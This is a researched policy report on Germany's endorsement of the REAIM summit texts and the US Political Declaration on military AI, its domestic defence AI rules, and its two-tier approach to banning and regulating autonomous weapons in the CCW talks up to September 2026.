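# Germany's endorsement of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and of the REAIM summit documents

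## Which documents Germany endorsed, and when

Germany has endorsed several international documents on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Three came out of the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM): the Call to Action of The Hague (2023), the Blueprint for Action of Seoul (2024) and the Pathways to Action of A Coruña (2026). Another is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. Germany also takes part in talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, where states are discussing whether to write new law.

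An endorsement is a government's public statement that it supports a text. It creates a political commitment but no legal duty, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the American text neither changes the existing legal obligations of the endorsing states nor adds new ones. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped to develop the Declaration, so this is close to an official reading. Existing law applies with or without an endorsement. Steene and Jenks note that the basic principles of the law of armed conflict are customary law and bind every state.

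The summit texts are also not legally binding, though a government that departs from one may face criticism at home or from allies. But in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), analysts at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, treat the number of endorsers as an indicator of how far states support limits on military AI.

### The summits, the Declaration and the Geneva talks

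The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits in 2023, outside the United Nations. The Netherlands hosted the first, South Korea the second and Spain the third. Ministers, officials, companies, academics and civil society groups attend. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, has advised all three hosts. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, ministers were to settle the third summit's outcome document on the second day, and the organisers would then announce which states had endorsed it. Each government decides for itself whether to endorse, so a state that dislikes the text can stay out but cannot stop the others from going ahead.

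The United States launched the Political Declaration at the first of these summits, on 16 February 2023. Few states endorsed the original version. Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, that the US then revised the text to win more support. They write that one of the main changes was to drop a reference to AI in nuclear command and control, because some governments thought it legitimised nuclear weapons. The revised version, with ten measures for the development and use of military AI, came out in November 2023. It covers far more than weapons, and Steene and Jenks include software for intelligence analysis, recruitment and even payroll in its scope.

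The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. For more than a decade, its member states have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to formulate, by consensus, the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance whether that instrument should be legally binding (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026, in the SIPRI chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*). In practice, any single state can therefore hold up a result, which makes the CCW slower than a summit, but a new protocol would bind the states that ratified it. Member states scheduled a Review Conference for November 2026 to decide on any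 further mandate.

### The Hague Call to Action, February 2023

Two government papers confirm Germany's endorsements. *Germany's national contribution* (2025), a submission to the UN Secretary-General dated 11 April 2025, lists the Hague and Seoul texts and the Political Declaration. The A Coruña text came later, and an answer to parliament of March 2026 confirms that Germany endorsed it.

The Hague summit took place on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch government's *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023) reports that about 2,000 delegates attended, and Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* reports that they included representatives of more than 80 countries. The summit's Call to Action (REAIM, 2023) has 25 points and ends by inviting "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, so companies and research bodies could support it alongside governments.

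Counts of the endorsing states differ. Vestner and François-Blouin, in *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, counted 57, including Germany. Courthouse News reported 60, and the Reuters correspondent Sterling (2023), in *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, reported more than 60. The figure of 57 seems more reliable because Vestner and François-Blouin wrote a month after the summit, after the first rush of reporting, and RSIS later gave the total as "more than 50".

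The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, but at least one of them has not endorsed each of the later summit texts and the Political Declaration. Russia was absent because the organisers had not invited it, according to TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree to address concerns over AI*.

### The Political Declaration, November 2023

US Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of states to join the Declaration in London on 1 November 2023. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists 31 states besides the United States, including Germany. It does not give the date each country joined, so the exact day Germany joined is uncertain, but it was no later than 1 November 2023.

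More governments endorsed the declaration within days. On 13 November the U.S. State Department named 45 states besides the US in *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). The Netherlands and South Korea, the two founders of REAIM, are on this second list but not the first, so Germany endorsed slightly earlier than both. China and Russia are on neither list. Later that month, Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, from the Pentagon's news service, put the total at 47.

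By the end of December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Palayer and Bruun. The endorsing states had by then held a first plenary meeting in Washington, in March 2024, and set up three working groups. Just Security reports that this activity stopped after the change of US administration in 2025. Germany's endorsement remains in place, but the United States, which sponsored the Declaration, no longer runs the meetings meant to put it into practice.

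### The Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Attendance was higher than at The Hague, with 96 nations sending government representatives according to Lee's Reuters report, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. The South Korean Foreign Ministry (2024) counted 61 states supporting the Blueprint for Action when the meeting closed. Palayer and Bruun give 63, which suggests that a couple of governments joined afterwards.

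Germany signed the Blueprint along with France and the United Kingdom, as DW reported in *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). The United States also signed. China, the second-largest military power to have backed the Hague text, sent a delegation but did not endorse the Blueprint, and neither did India or Israel. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to wording on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US had removed the nuclear question from its own Declaration to gain supporters. The organisers again did not invite Russia, this time citing its invasion of Ukraine.

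Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in Seoul that it was realistic to accept "that we will never have the whole world on board". About 30 of the governments present had not endorsed the summit document.

Germany backed two related texts in the months after the Seoul summit. It was in the core group of co-sponsors of UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea submitted. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. Germany also endorsed the Paris Declaration, a political text on keeping weapons that use AI under human control, which came out of the AI Action Summit in February 2025.

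Germany also co-sponsored the follow-up UN resolution, 80/58, in December 2025, but this time the United States voted against. Under that resolution, states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for an informal exchange on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first such gathering under UN auspices.

### The A Coruña Pathways to Action, February 2026

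The third summit was due in September 2025, but the organisers postponed it, and it met in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The widely repeated figure of 35 endorsements from 85 states comes from a Reuters report. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, wrote from the summit on 5 February that 35 of the 85 countries attending had signed that day. Germany was one of them. The United States and China were not. (The same report has China staying out in 2023 as well, which conflicts with Sterling's account for Reuters at the time and with RSIS.)

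The number of endorsers has grown since the summit, when 35 of 85 states endorsed the text. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February, and an undated list on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) page has 45, including Germany but not the United States, China or Russia. Even with the later endorsements, the share is lower than at the earlier summits. At The Hague, roughly seven in ten of the states present endorsed the text, and in Seoul just under two in three did. At A Coruña, about four in ten did on the day, and the later endorsements raised the share to a little over half.

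Delegates gave Waldersee several reasons for the reluctance. Tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing any joint text. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which each government wants responsible limits but fears restricting itself while its adversaries stay free. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with a document more concrete than its predecessors. These explanations are compatible, and the number of signatures doesn't show which of them apply.

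Another explanation is that the new UN track had drawn support away from the summits. RSIS rejects this, arguing that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions themselves to carry the summits' ideas to more states. This is a good argument about what the sponsors intended but a weaker one about how other governments behaved, since a state with a seat in the UN discussion might well see less need to sign a summit text.

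The American refusal fits a wider change of policy. The Biden administration had endorsed the Hague and Seoul texts and written the Political Declaration. In January 2026 the US defence department, now called the Department of War, published an AI strategy in which it called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". According to Just Security, responsible AI appears only in a subtitle of the strategy. When the US voted against the UN's second resolution on military AI, its diplomats had argued that the text risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology.

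China's position is less clear. Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official at the Chinese foreign ministry, led a delegation to A Coruña and said there that weapon systems should always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. That principle is close to those in the document, but China declined to endorse it. Russia did not take part. The Pathways to Action became the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed. RSIS does not conclude that the summits have become pointless, since middle powers started them and can keep them going.

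On 31 March 2026, the German government confirmed to parliament that Germany had endorsed the Pathways to Action, and said that Germany was taking its contents into account in all related regulations. The government was replying to members of the opposition party Alternative für Deutschland, who had asked which points of the document it would turn into law or military regulations. The Bundestag printed the reply as *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (2026).

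The members also asked who represents Germany in these forums. The government replied that the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence do so at the REAIM summits and in the Geneva expert group, and that the delegates' rank depends on the meeting's format and subject. Neither this reply nor the government's 2025 submission to the UN names any individuals, and the Dutch government's statement on the Hague summit quotes only the two Dutch ministers who hosted it. None of these documents shows who spoke for Germany at The Hague or in Seoul.

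## What the documents ask of Germany and what it has done

### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The Political Declaration contains the firmest commitment of the four texts. The endorsing states promise that they "will" implement its measures, release appropriate information about how they do so and keep discussing them with one another. The measures are lettered A to J in the U.S. State Department's final text. The REAIM documents invite governments, companies and others to act in certain ways.

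Under measure A, armed forces should adopt the Declaration's principles. Under measure B, states should take steps such as legal reviews so that their use of military AI complies with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. A legal review examines, before a weapon enters service, whether its use would break international law. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol (1977) to the Geneva Conventions already requires Germany to review new weapons. Measure B therefore matters to Germany mostly for AI that does not clearly count as a weapon, such as planning software.

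Under measure C, senior officials should oversee AI with high-consequence uses, including weapons. Steene and Jenks cite as an example a Pentagon directive that requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Measure D is about minimising unintended bias. Steene and Jenks think no one can eliminate such bias completely, and point out that some bias is deliberate, for instance when promotion software favours people with language skills.

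Measure E calls for appropriate care by the staff involved. Measure F, on transparency, says a military's own personnel should be able to understand and audit the data, methods and documents behind a system. Steene and Jenks make clear that this gives no access to anyone outside the defence establishment, so a ministry can meet measure F in full without showing anything to parliament or the public.

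Measure G covers training for the people who use AI or approve its use, so that they know a system's limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without thinking about it. Under the last three measures, a system should have explicit, well-defined uses (H), developers should test it rigorously within those uses for as long as it is in service (I), and it should have safeguards against failure (J). These safeguards include the ability to detect unintended consequences and a way to disengage or deactivate the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

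None of the measures sets a threshold, such as a maximum error rate, and the Declaration creates no body to check compliance. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". That makes them easy to endorse but makes it hard to prove that a state has ignored one.

The February 2023 version had twelve measures. One, which the US later dropped, asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Another, a call for further discussions, was moved to the list of commitments, which left ten measures.

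### What the three REAIM texts added

The Hague Call to Action, the REAIM text of 2023, is mostly a list of acknowledgements. Its supporters concede that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to. They also recognise that adopting AI too slowly may bring a military disadvantage, and that adopting it before enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. The most concrete request in the text is that states develop national frameworks, strategies and principles for responsible military AI.

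The Seoul Blueprint of 2024 called for human control and involvement in decisions on using nuclear weapons, a subject the Americans had dropped. China objected to this wording. The Blueprint also called for human involvement in military AI more generally, including human judgement and control over the use of force.

At A Coruña, REAIM turned to practical measures, and the resulting Pathways to Action list specific tools: risk assessments that states update as conditions change, audit trails, incident reporting, reviews after operations, and time for soldiers to get to know a system before using it on operations. They encourage each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". They also suggest that governments share their methods for legal reviews, visit one another's facilities and consider crisis communication arrangements. Many of these points begin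 with a soft verb such as "consider", "encourage" or "promote". Although the Pathways are more detailed than the Declaration in most respects, they have no equivalent of its measure on switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The four texts differ most on what people must do when a weapon uses AI.

| Text | Role of humans | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Call to Action, 2023 | Humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions; human oversight of AI systems | Nothing |
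| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Use within a responsible human chain of command and control; trained staff make informed judgements | Nothing (the February version had a passage) |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Human control and involvement in decisions on use |
| A Coruña Pathways, 2026 | AI supports human judgement and does not replace it; the degree of involvement depends on context; clear chains of command | Nothing |

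Control is a person's ability to direct or limit a weapon, but a commander can be held responsible for the result of an attack that nobody was able to stop. A state could field a weapon that picks its own targets and still comply with the Hague text and the Declaration, as long as a commander ordered its use and the other safeguards were in place. Such a weapon is harder to reconcile with the Seoul text, though that text does not define control either. The A Coruña text does not contain the phrase "human control."

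Germany has addressed AI and nuclear weapons outside these documents. In June 2024 it hosted a conference in Berlin on AI and weapons of mass destruction, and in its 2025 submission to the UN it warned that AI in nuclear command and control might have serious repercussions for strategic stability.

### An illustrative example: a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a defence ministry wants to buy one whose software recognises armoured vehicles in a camera image. An operator confirms each attack, but if the enemy jams the radio link, the munition can complete its final approach alone. This example does not describe a particular German weapon. Before fielding it, a ministry that had endorsed the Declaration should be able to show roughly the following.

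The project would need an order applying the Declaration's principles to it (A) and a written legal review (B). The review would have to cover the jammed mode as well as the normal one, because the operator can no longer intervene when the system is jammed. A senior official should oversee the project during development and before deployment, with access to the test results and the legal review (C).

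To address bias (measure D), the ministry should have error rates for different landscapes, seasons and types of vehicle. A model trained mostly on summer images of tanks may do badly in snow, or mistake a tractor for a tank. Measure E would require clear duties for everyone involved, including the people who load target data before a flight. Under measure F, the ministry's engineers should be able to inspect the training data and design documents. If the manufacturer refuses, flight testing cannot make up for the missing access.

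Operators would need training on the system's mistakes as well as its successes (G). An instructor could have the software propose wrong targets during an exercise and count how often operators approve them. The ministry would also need a written statement of what the munition is for, such as attacks on armoured vehicles in a bounded area away from towns (H). It would need test results from those conditions, with new tests after each software update (I).

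Measure J is the hardest to meet because an operator whose link is jammed cannot call off an attack, so the safeguard has to be in the munition itself. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, has a section on lost data links. The defence journalist Wiegold (2026), in *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen*, quotes the conditions the paper lists from the wider debate: the weapon should attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, within a very small area and time window, and should deactivate itself or return to base once it is outside those limits. A ministry that could demonstrate this in tests would have good evidence that it meets measure J. A munition that kept searching for any vehicle of the right shape after losing contact would be much harder to justify.

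### What Germany has done

Germany's most visible role under the Declaration is in the working group on oversight, which it was co-chairing with Austria when it made a submission to the UN in April 2025. The submission mentions no results from the group. The Declaration's meetings have stopped, so the co-chairmanship is evidence of German effort up to 2025 but little evidence of effort after that.

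*Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an AI concept from Germany's defence ministry (BMVg), sets out how the ministry and the armed forces (Bundeswehr) may develop and use AI. It took effect on 9 April 2026, two months after the A Coruña summit, and a public version followed.

Much of what Germany has done corresponds closely to the endorsed texts. Weapons with AI components go through the Article 36 legal review, separately from a general check that an AI system complies with law, NATO principles and ethical norms. Germany applies no special legal standard to AI or drones. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026), the government told members of parliament in November that armed unmanned systems fall under the same international and constitutional rules as other weapons.

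The testing rules are the most detailed part of the BMVg concept. Validators must not have worked directly on the system's development, and testers may not reuse its training data. High-risk systems must pass a set of "zero-failure" tests, and retrained models must be validated again. Automatic logs, kept in storage that nobody can alter, record inputs, outputs and changes. These provisions go well beyond the Declaration's generally worded measures on auditing and testing.

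The training rules are more uneven. Everyone with access to the Bundeswehr's IT system is to receive basic instruction in AI, but the BMVg wants this instruction to take little effort and tells planners to avoid time-intensive courses. People who work with AI regularly receive more training, including on bias and humanitarian law, and projects set their own training for particular weapons. Managers are to learn how to permit and limit the use of AI and take responsibility for it.

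Senior oversight is less clear. Asked whether Germany had a body like France's defence AI agency, which pools expertise to bring AI into the forces faster, the government told the Bundestag in March 2026 that the ministry had created the post of chief AI officer. The post sounds like the focal point that the A Coruña text recommends. The AI concept provides for two such officers, one for the ministry's whole area of responsibility and one for the Bundeswehr, together with a council. Their tasks include both finding new uses for AI and putting the governance rules into effect. The BMVg says this structure does not change existing responsibilities. The public version of the concept describes nothing like the two senior reviews that the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons, and no general rule on deactivating a weapon that behaves in unintended ways.

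The ministry generally holds that rules should enable responsible use of AI and not substantially restrict or delay it. Its risk management must also consider the risks of not using AI, such as inferiority to an enemy. This is compatible with the Hague text, in which Germany and the other endorsers recognised the military disadvantage of adopting AI too slowly, though critics may see it as biasing decisions in favour of AI.

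By the spring of 2026, Germany had a structure and a set of principles for governing AI, but several of the working instruments were still missing. The government told the Bundestag that AI governance was "established", but the concept that took effect nine days later leaves the detailed regulation on AI risk management to a later document. The checklist for regular audits is also still to come. The BMVg plans to use a NATO toolkit for assessing responsible AI if NATO's own trials of it succeed.

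It is also doubtful how much of this comes from REAIM or the Declaration, despite the government's assurance to parliament about the A Coruña text. The BMVg names both in a footnote listing initiatives in which Germany takes part, and traces the need for AI governance mainly to the EU's AI Act and NATO's AI strategy. (The Act exempts AI that serves exclusively military purposes, but the ministry also runs personnel and administrative systems.) Germany had helped to write NATO's principles in 2021, before the first REAIM summit. So most of the German rules would probably exist without the endorsed texts, even though they overlap with them.

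### Human control in the German rules

Germany's clearest commitment on human control comes from the Paris Declaration of February 2025. The defence ministry (BMVg) cites it as the source of a political obligation to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of force. Germany and France have specified that this means people must understand how the weapon works, be able to assess its reliability, set its mission (including the types of target, the duration and the area), and take responsibility for the decision to use it.

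Most of these conditions apply before launch. The list is not exhaustive, but none of its conditions requires a person to approve each target or be able to stop an attack. The BMVg explicitly distinguishes human control from human interaction. It says people should take part in selecting and engaging targets whenever possible, but that not every use of a weapon requires this. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

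For *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative outlet Correctiv, Eckert (2026) asked the ministry what this means in practice. A spokeswoman said that a ship's defence system, once a human has released it, could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats by itself. She said that suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers could also take place without further human interaction. The second example is more troubling because enemy positions contain people and may be near civilians. The ministry did not specify which steps of an attack a human must always take.

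In Eckert's view, Germany now defines human control more broadly than before. The ministry now openly accepts attacks in which nobody intervenes after activation. In 2020 the government had told parliament that a human must decide on, control and answer for the use of a weapon "with its limits and conditions". But a commander can set limits and conditions in advance, so the 2020 wording leaves room for the new policy. The ministry still maintains that the decision to use force stays with humans, and the Bundeswehr (2026) similarly says that people will continue to make the important decisions under its AI strategy. Accepting such attacks is consistent with the Political Declaration and the A Coruña text, since both let the human role vary with context.

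Current practice is more cautious than the rules require. According to Wiegold, a human still supervises how the Bundeswehr's loitering munitions find and select targets, though the software does much of the finding and selecting and the operator only confirms or approves the steps. In the AI concept, the BMVg defines lethal autonomous weapons narrowly, as weapons that perceive, decide, act and learn without any human influence or control and whose main purpose is to use lethal force exclusively against people. A munition for destroying tanks would fall outside this definition, no matter how independently it operated.

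The ministry may have more detailed guidance. Section 4.3 of the Deutscher Bundestag paper of November 2026 covers ministry guidelines for human control. Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported in May that the ministry's guidelines on human oversight were ready after years of work. These guidelines could be the AI concept itself, which took effect in April, or a separate document. If they are separate, the list that Germany drew up with France is the best public indication of their content.

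### What outsiders cannot check

The public version of the AI concept is largely based on a classified one. The government told the Bundestag that the concept had 46 pages plus annexes and followed an AI roadmap. The public version has 36 pages before the annexes and no roadmap section. Layout could explain some of the difference in length, but the schedule for putting the rules into practice is evidently not public.

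The government has not identified which regulations take the A Coruña text into account, so outsiders cannot compare them with it point by point. When asked whether the Bundeswehr requires manufacturers to disclose their source code, it told the Bundestag only that it makes contractual provision for key technologies. It was also asked who would be responsible if a software error led an autonomous system to attack civilians, and replied that a legal assessment was possible only case by case. That position is legally defensible, but parliament still does not know which official would have to answer for the attack first.

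The larger gap is in public information about individual weapons. An outsider can read that the ministry requires legal reviews, independent validation and tests, but not whether a particular loitering munition passed them, with what error rate, or who approved it. This secrecy is partly justified, because an enemy could exploit published weaknesses. The Declaration also allows some secrecy, since endorsing states promise to release only "appropriate" information. Germany could publish more without revealing weaknesses, for example how many AI-enabled weapons it has reviewed under Article 36 and how many it has rejected or sent back for changes.

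## The German government's case for pursuing both tracks

### Why the government wants both

The German government sees no conflict between endorsing voluntary texts and seeking a ban in Geneva. Its reasoning appears in several UN submissions and answers to parliament, and much of it concerns what each track can do that the other cannot.

The REAIM texts and the Political Declaration apply to all military uses of AI, including logistics and planning software. The CCW's expert group deals only with lethal autonomous weapons, so even a strict new protocol would not cover most military AI. Voluntary texts are also quicker to agree on because willing governments can go ahead without the rest, while the CCW talks in Geneva have yet to produce a binding rule.

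The CCW's advantage is its membership of 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel, whereas Russia has taken part in none of the REAIM summits. Germany's *Working Paper* (2024), submitted to the CCW that November, called the convention "uniquely suited" to prohibiting fully autonomous weapons and regulating others. Germany's ambassador told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the country had given 50,000 euros that year to help delegates from poorer states take part, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026).

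Singapore has made the case for broad membership more bluntly than Germany has. According to the next day's United Nations transcript, its delegate warned that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. That is a good reason to negotiate in the CCW, but needing those states to take part also gives them a great deal of power over the result.

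In its April 2025 submission to the UN, the German government wrote that it contributed to the Political Declaration "in full complementarity". The phrase directly follows a paragraph on REAIM, so read strictly, it describes how the two voluntary efforts fit together. The Geneva talks appear two paragraphs later. But the government ended the submission by promising to broaden support for political commitments and to keep working in the expert group, and it called the existing processes together an excellent framework, so the complementarity claim can fairly be read as covering all of them. The submission does not explain how a voluntary text would help bring about a binding one.

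The government also wrote twice that technological progress must not be hampered. Its main reason is that the technology is dual-use, meaning the same software can serve civilian and military purposes. In March 2026 it told the Bundestag that the armed forces needed AI-supported weapons. Asked whether NATO purchases of loitering munitions might start an arms race, it replied that credible deterrence, including with such weapons, was essential to German security. So Germany wants to rule out one category of weapon and attach conditions to the others, rather than slow down military AI in general.

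### The strategy in Geneva, from 2021 to 2025

France and Germany's *Outline for a normative and operational framework on emerging technologies* (2021) already contained most of the German position. Member states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human chain of command and control". Other weapons with autonomous functions would remain lawful under certain conditions. The two governments also proposed a committee of technical experts to follow new developments, as they had first done in 2017.

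A year later five more states joined them. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden's *Working paper* (2022) set out what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which is to outlaw some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The seven governments dropped the expert committee but were more specific about the regulations, which follow a weapon through its life:

- During development, states would test whether the weapon is reliable and predictable, and carry out a legal review.
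- During deployment, people would define the mission, including the types of target and limits on area and time, and monitor the weapon's reliability.
- During use, people would judge whether an attack complies with humanitarian law, and would have to approve any substantial change to the mission. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon, "unless technically not feasible".
- Afterwards, states would review what the weapon had done, where feasible, and investigate credible reports of violations.

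Under the 2022 proposal's exception for technical feasibility, a loitering munition with a jammed radio link would not be unlawful merely because nobody could switch it off. The limits on area, time and targets would have to constrain it instead.

Both papers leave the legal form open. The 2021 outline proposes a "framework" with measures that each state would carry out at home. In the 2022 paper, seven governments wanted states to "commit" to the ban and the regulations but did not say whether by treaty. Germany used firmer language in November 2024, when it promised to work towards "an effective prohibition" within the CCW, but it still did not mention a protocol.

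By April 2025 Germany was coordinating the positions of several states in the "two-tier group", which supports this approach. Later that year Germany moved closer to calling for negotiations. The Dutch chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising a "rolling text" of possible elements since 2024. According to the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 42 countries, this text followed the two-tier approach and was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Germany is among the 44 states behind the *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, which presented the same position to the CCW's annual meeting in November.

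Support kept growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 76 states that had backed negotiations on the text by early September 2026. Seventy of them are parties to the convention. That is a majority of its parties, but the body works by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations on its own.

Germany has treated the UN General Assembly as a way to support the Geneva talks, not bypass them. In 2024 it thanked Austria for including wording in that year's Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons about the expert group's central role, and hoped that talks in New York would "complement" the group's work. Germany's *Statement on Conventional Weapons, UN General Assembly, 80th Session, First Committee* (2025) again calls on the group's members to fulfil their mandate. This is consistent with the argument about membership, since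 a treaty that the Assembly started without the major military powers would lack the membership Germany values in the CCW.

### Three classes of weapon

The Alternative für Deutschland members who asked about the A Coruña text also asked how the government could argue for bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for the same autonomous systems. In its reply to the Bundestag, the government in effect denied that they were the same systems. It distinguishes weapons with automated functions, weapons with autonomous functions under human control, and fully autonomous weapons beyond human control. It rejects fully autonomous weapons and seeks an international ban on them. It seeks international rules for weapons with autonomous functions under human control, so by its reasoning NATO standards for these weapons don't contradict its position in Geneva. It announced no such plans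 for weapons with automated functions. On coherence between the ministries, it said only that the responsible units work closely together.

This argument depends on what counts as human control. Germany uses the term "framework of human control", which it described in its 2025 submission to the UN as a set of technically possible steps that put clear boundaries around what a weapon's algorithm may do. Humanitarian law is a central part of those boundaries. The framework requires human judgement as well as technical control, and what is appropriate depends on the context. In its 2024 paper, Germany wanted every weapon, autonomous or not, to stay within such a framework.

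Suppose an officer launches a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles in a stretch of open country for the next twenty minutes. The officer knows from tests how well the munition recognises such vehicles and has checked that there are no civilians in the area. The munition then selects a vehicle and attacks it without further human approval. Under the German approach, this weapon has autonomous functions but is under human control, because people set the limits and the software stays within them. If the software could override those limits by extending the search area or attacking trucks, the munition would come much closer to the category that Germany wants banned.

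In Germany's view, a weapon can find, choose and attack a target by itself and still count as controlled. The defence ministry can therefore accept attacks without human intervention after activation while the government campaigns against full autonomy.

### The dispute over what the ban would cover

Critics object that a ban on weapons wholly beyond human control covers systems that no army wants, since commanders want weapons they can control. A weapon that chose which wars to fight, or that nobody could direct or answer for, would endanger its owner, so a government would lose nothing by giving it up.

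The wording of the German proposals gives the critics considerable support. In 2022 the seven governments wanted to outlaw weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Read literally, the ban covers only weapons that meet both conditions, so it might not cover a weapon that an officer had ordered into action, even if nobody could control it afterwards. The seven governments also held that such weapons were already unlawful, so by their own account the ban would confirm existing law more than add to it.

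Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) contains a wider proposal to prohibit weapons that inherently lack "meaningful" human control, along with all autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation would also accept the wording "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which was in the draft at the time. It is less flexible about the targeting of people, where its position differs in substance from Germany's. For example, the German defence ministry would allow suppressive fire without further human interaction.

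The reply to the critics is that the ban is only half of the proposal and that regulations would cover the weapons armies do want. The 2022 paper supports this reply. It would let states develop or use other autonomous weapons only if they met certain conditions, one of which is that people have sufficient assurance the weapon will act foreseeably. The regulations would therefore work as a second, stricter ban, ruling out a munition that hit unpredictable targets even if an officer were in charge of it.

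But the reply is only as strong as the regulations. If states weaken them or leave them voluntary, they will have prohibited only weapons that few governments would build anyway. The CCW's 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons is a useful comparison. That ban was narrow, but it required several countries to give up weapons they had been developing.

### The report of September 2026

The expert group held its last session under the old mandate from 31 August to 4 September 2026. It had spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. On the final evening, the chair proposed to stop the clock. Delegates adopted the report by consensus early on Saturday, but it is officially dated 4 September.

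The report contains the group's first agreed description, or "characterisation", of lethal autonomous weapons. Delegates spent much of the week on individual words. On 1 September, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Germany supported keeping the word "can" in the passage on identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Israel wanted to remove it, which would have tied the description more closely to the functions a system performs. Germany was also willing to add "with lethal force", as Israel and Greece wanted, as long as a later paragraph on non-lethal effects stayed in. Norway, Belgium and Denmark had more doubts about that phrase, partly because it might exclude some weapons.

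Germany largely got what it wanted on the word "can". According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair said that the description depends on what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered and rejected wording about a system's purpose or primary function. He also said that the description covers a weapon if people have chosen only a category of target and the machine decides which objects in it to attack, but not if people have themselves chosen the specific target or a specific group, such as a particular formation.

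The definition that Germany accepted in Geneva is awkward for the German defence ministry because it appears to include the loitering munition in the example above, which looks for any armoured vehicle in an area. The ministry's own narrow definition excludes it. Being included does not make the munition illegal, since the Geneva definition covers weapons to be regulated as well as weapons to be prohibited. But Germany now has two very different definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the chair himself called the Geneva text a working characterisation.

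Beyond the definition, the report confirms that humanitarian law applies and requires control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with it. It also covers risk reduction, responsibility and accountability. States disagree about how much of the two-tier approach the report keeps. According to the United Nations transcript of the September preparatory meeting, France and Spain said that the report kept the combination of prohibitions and regulations, while Cuba regretted that the report did not reflect that combination.

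The revised text left out considerable material. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which had been in every earlier version, and said that the language on prohibitions was weaker. France listed further omissions, including details on testing and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission.

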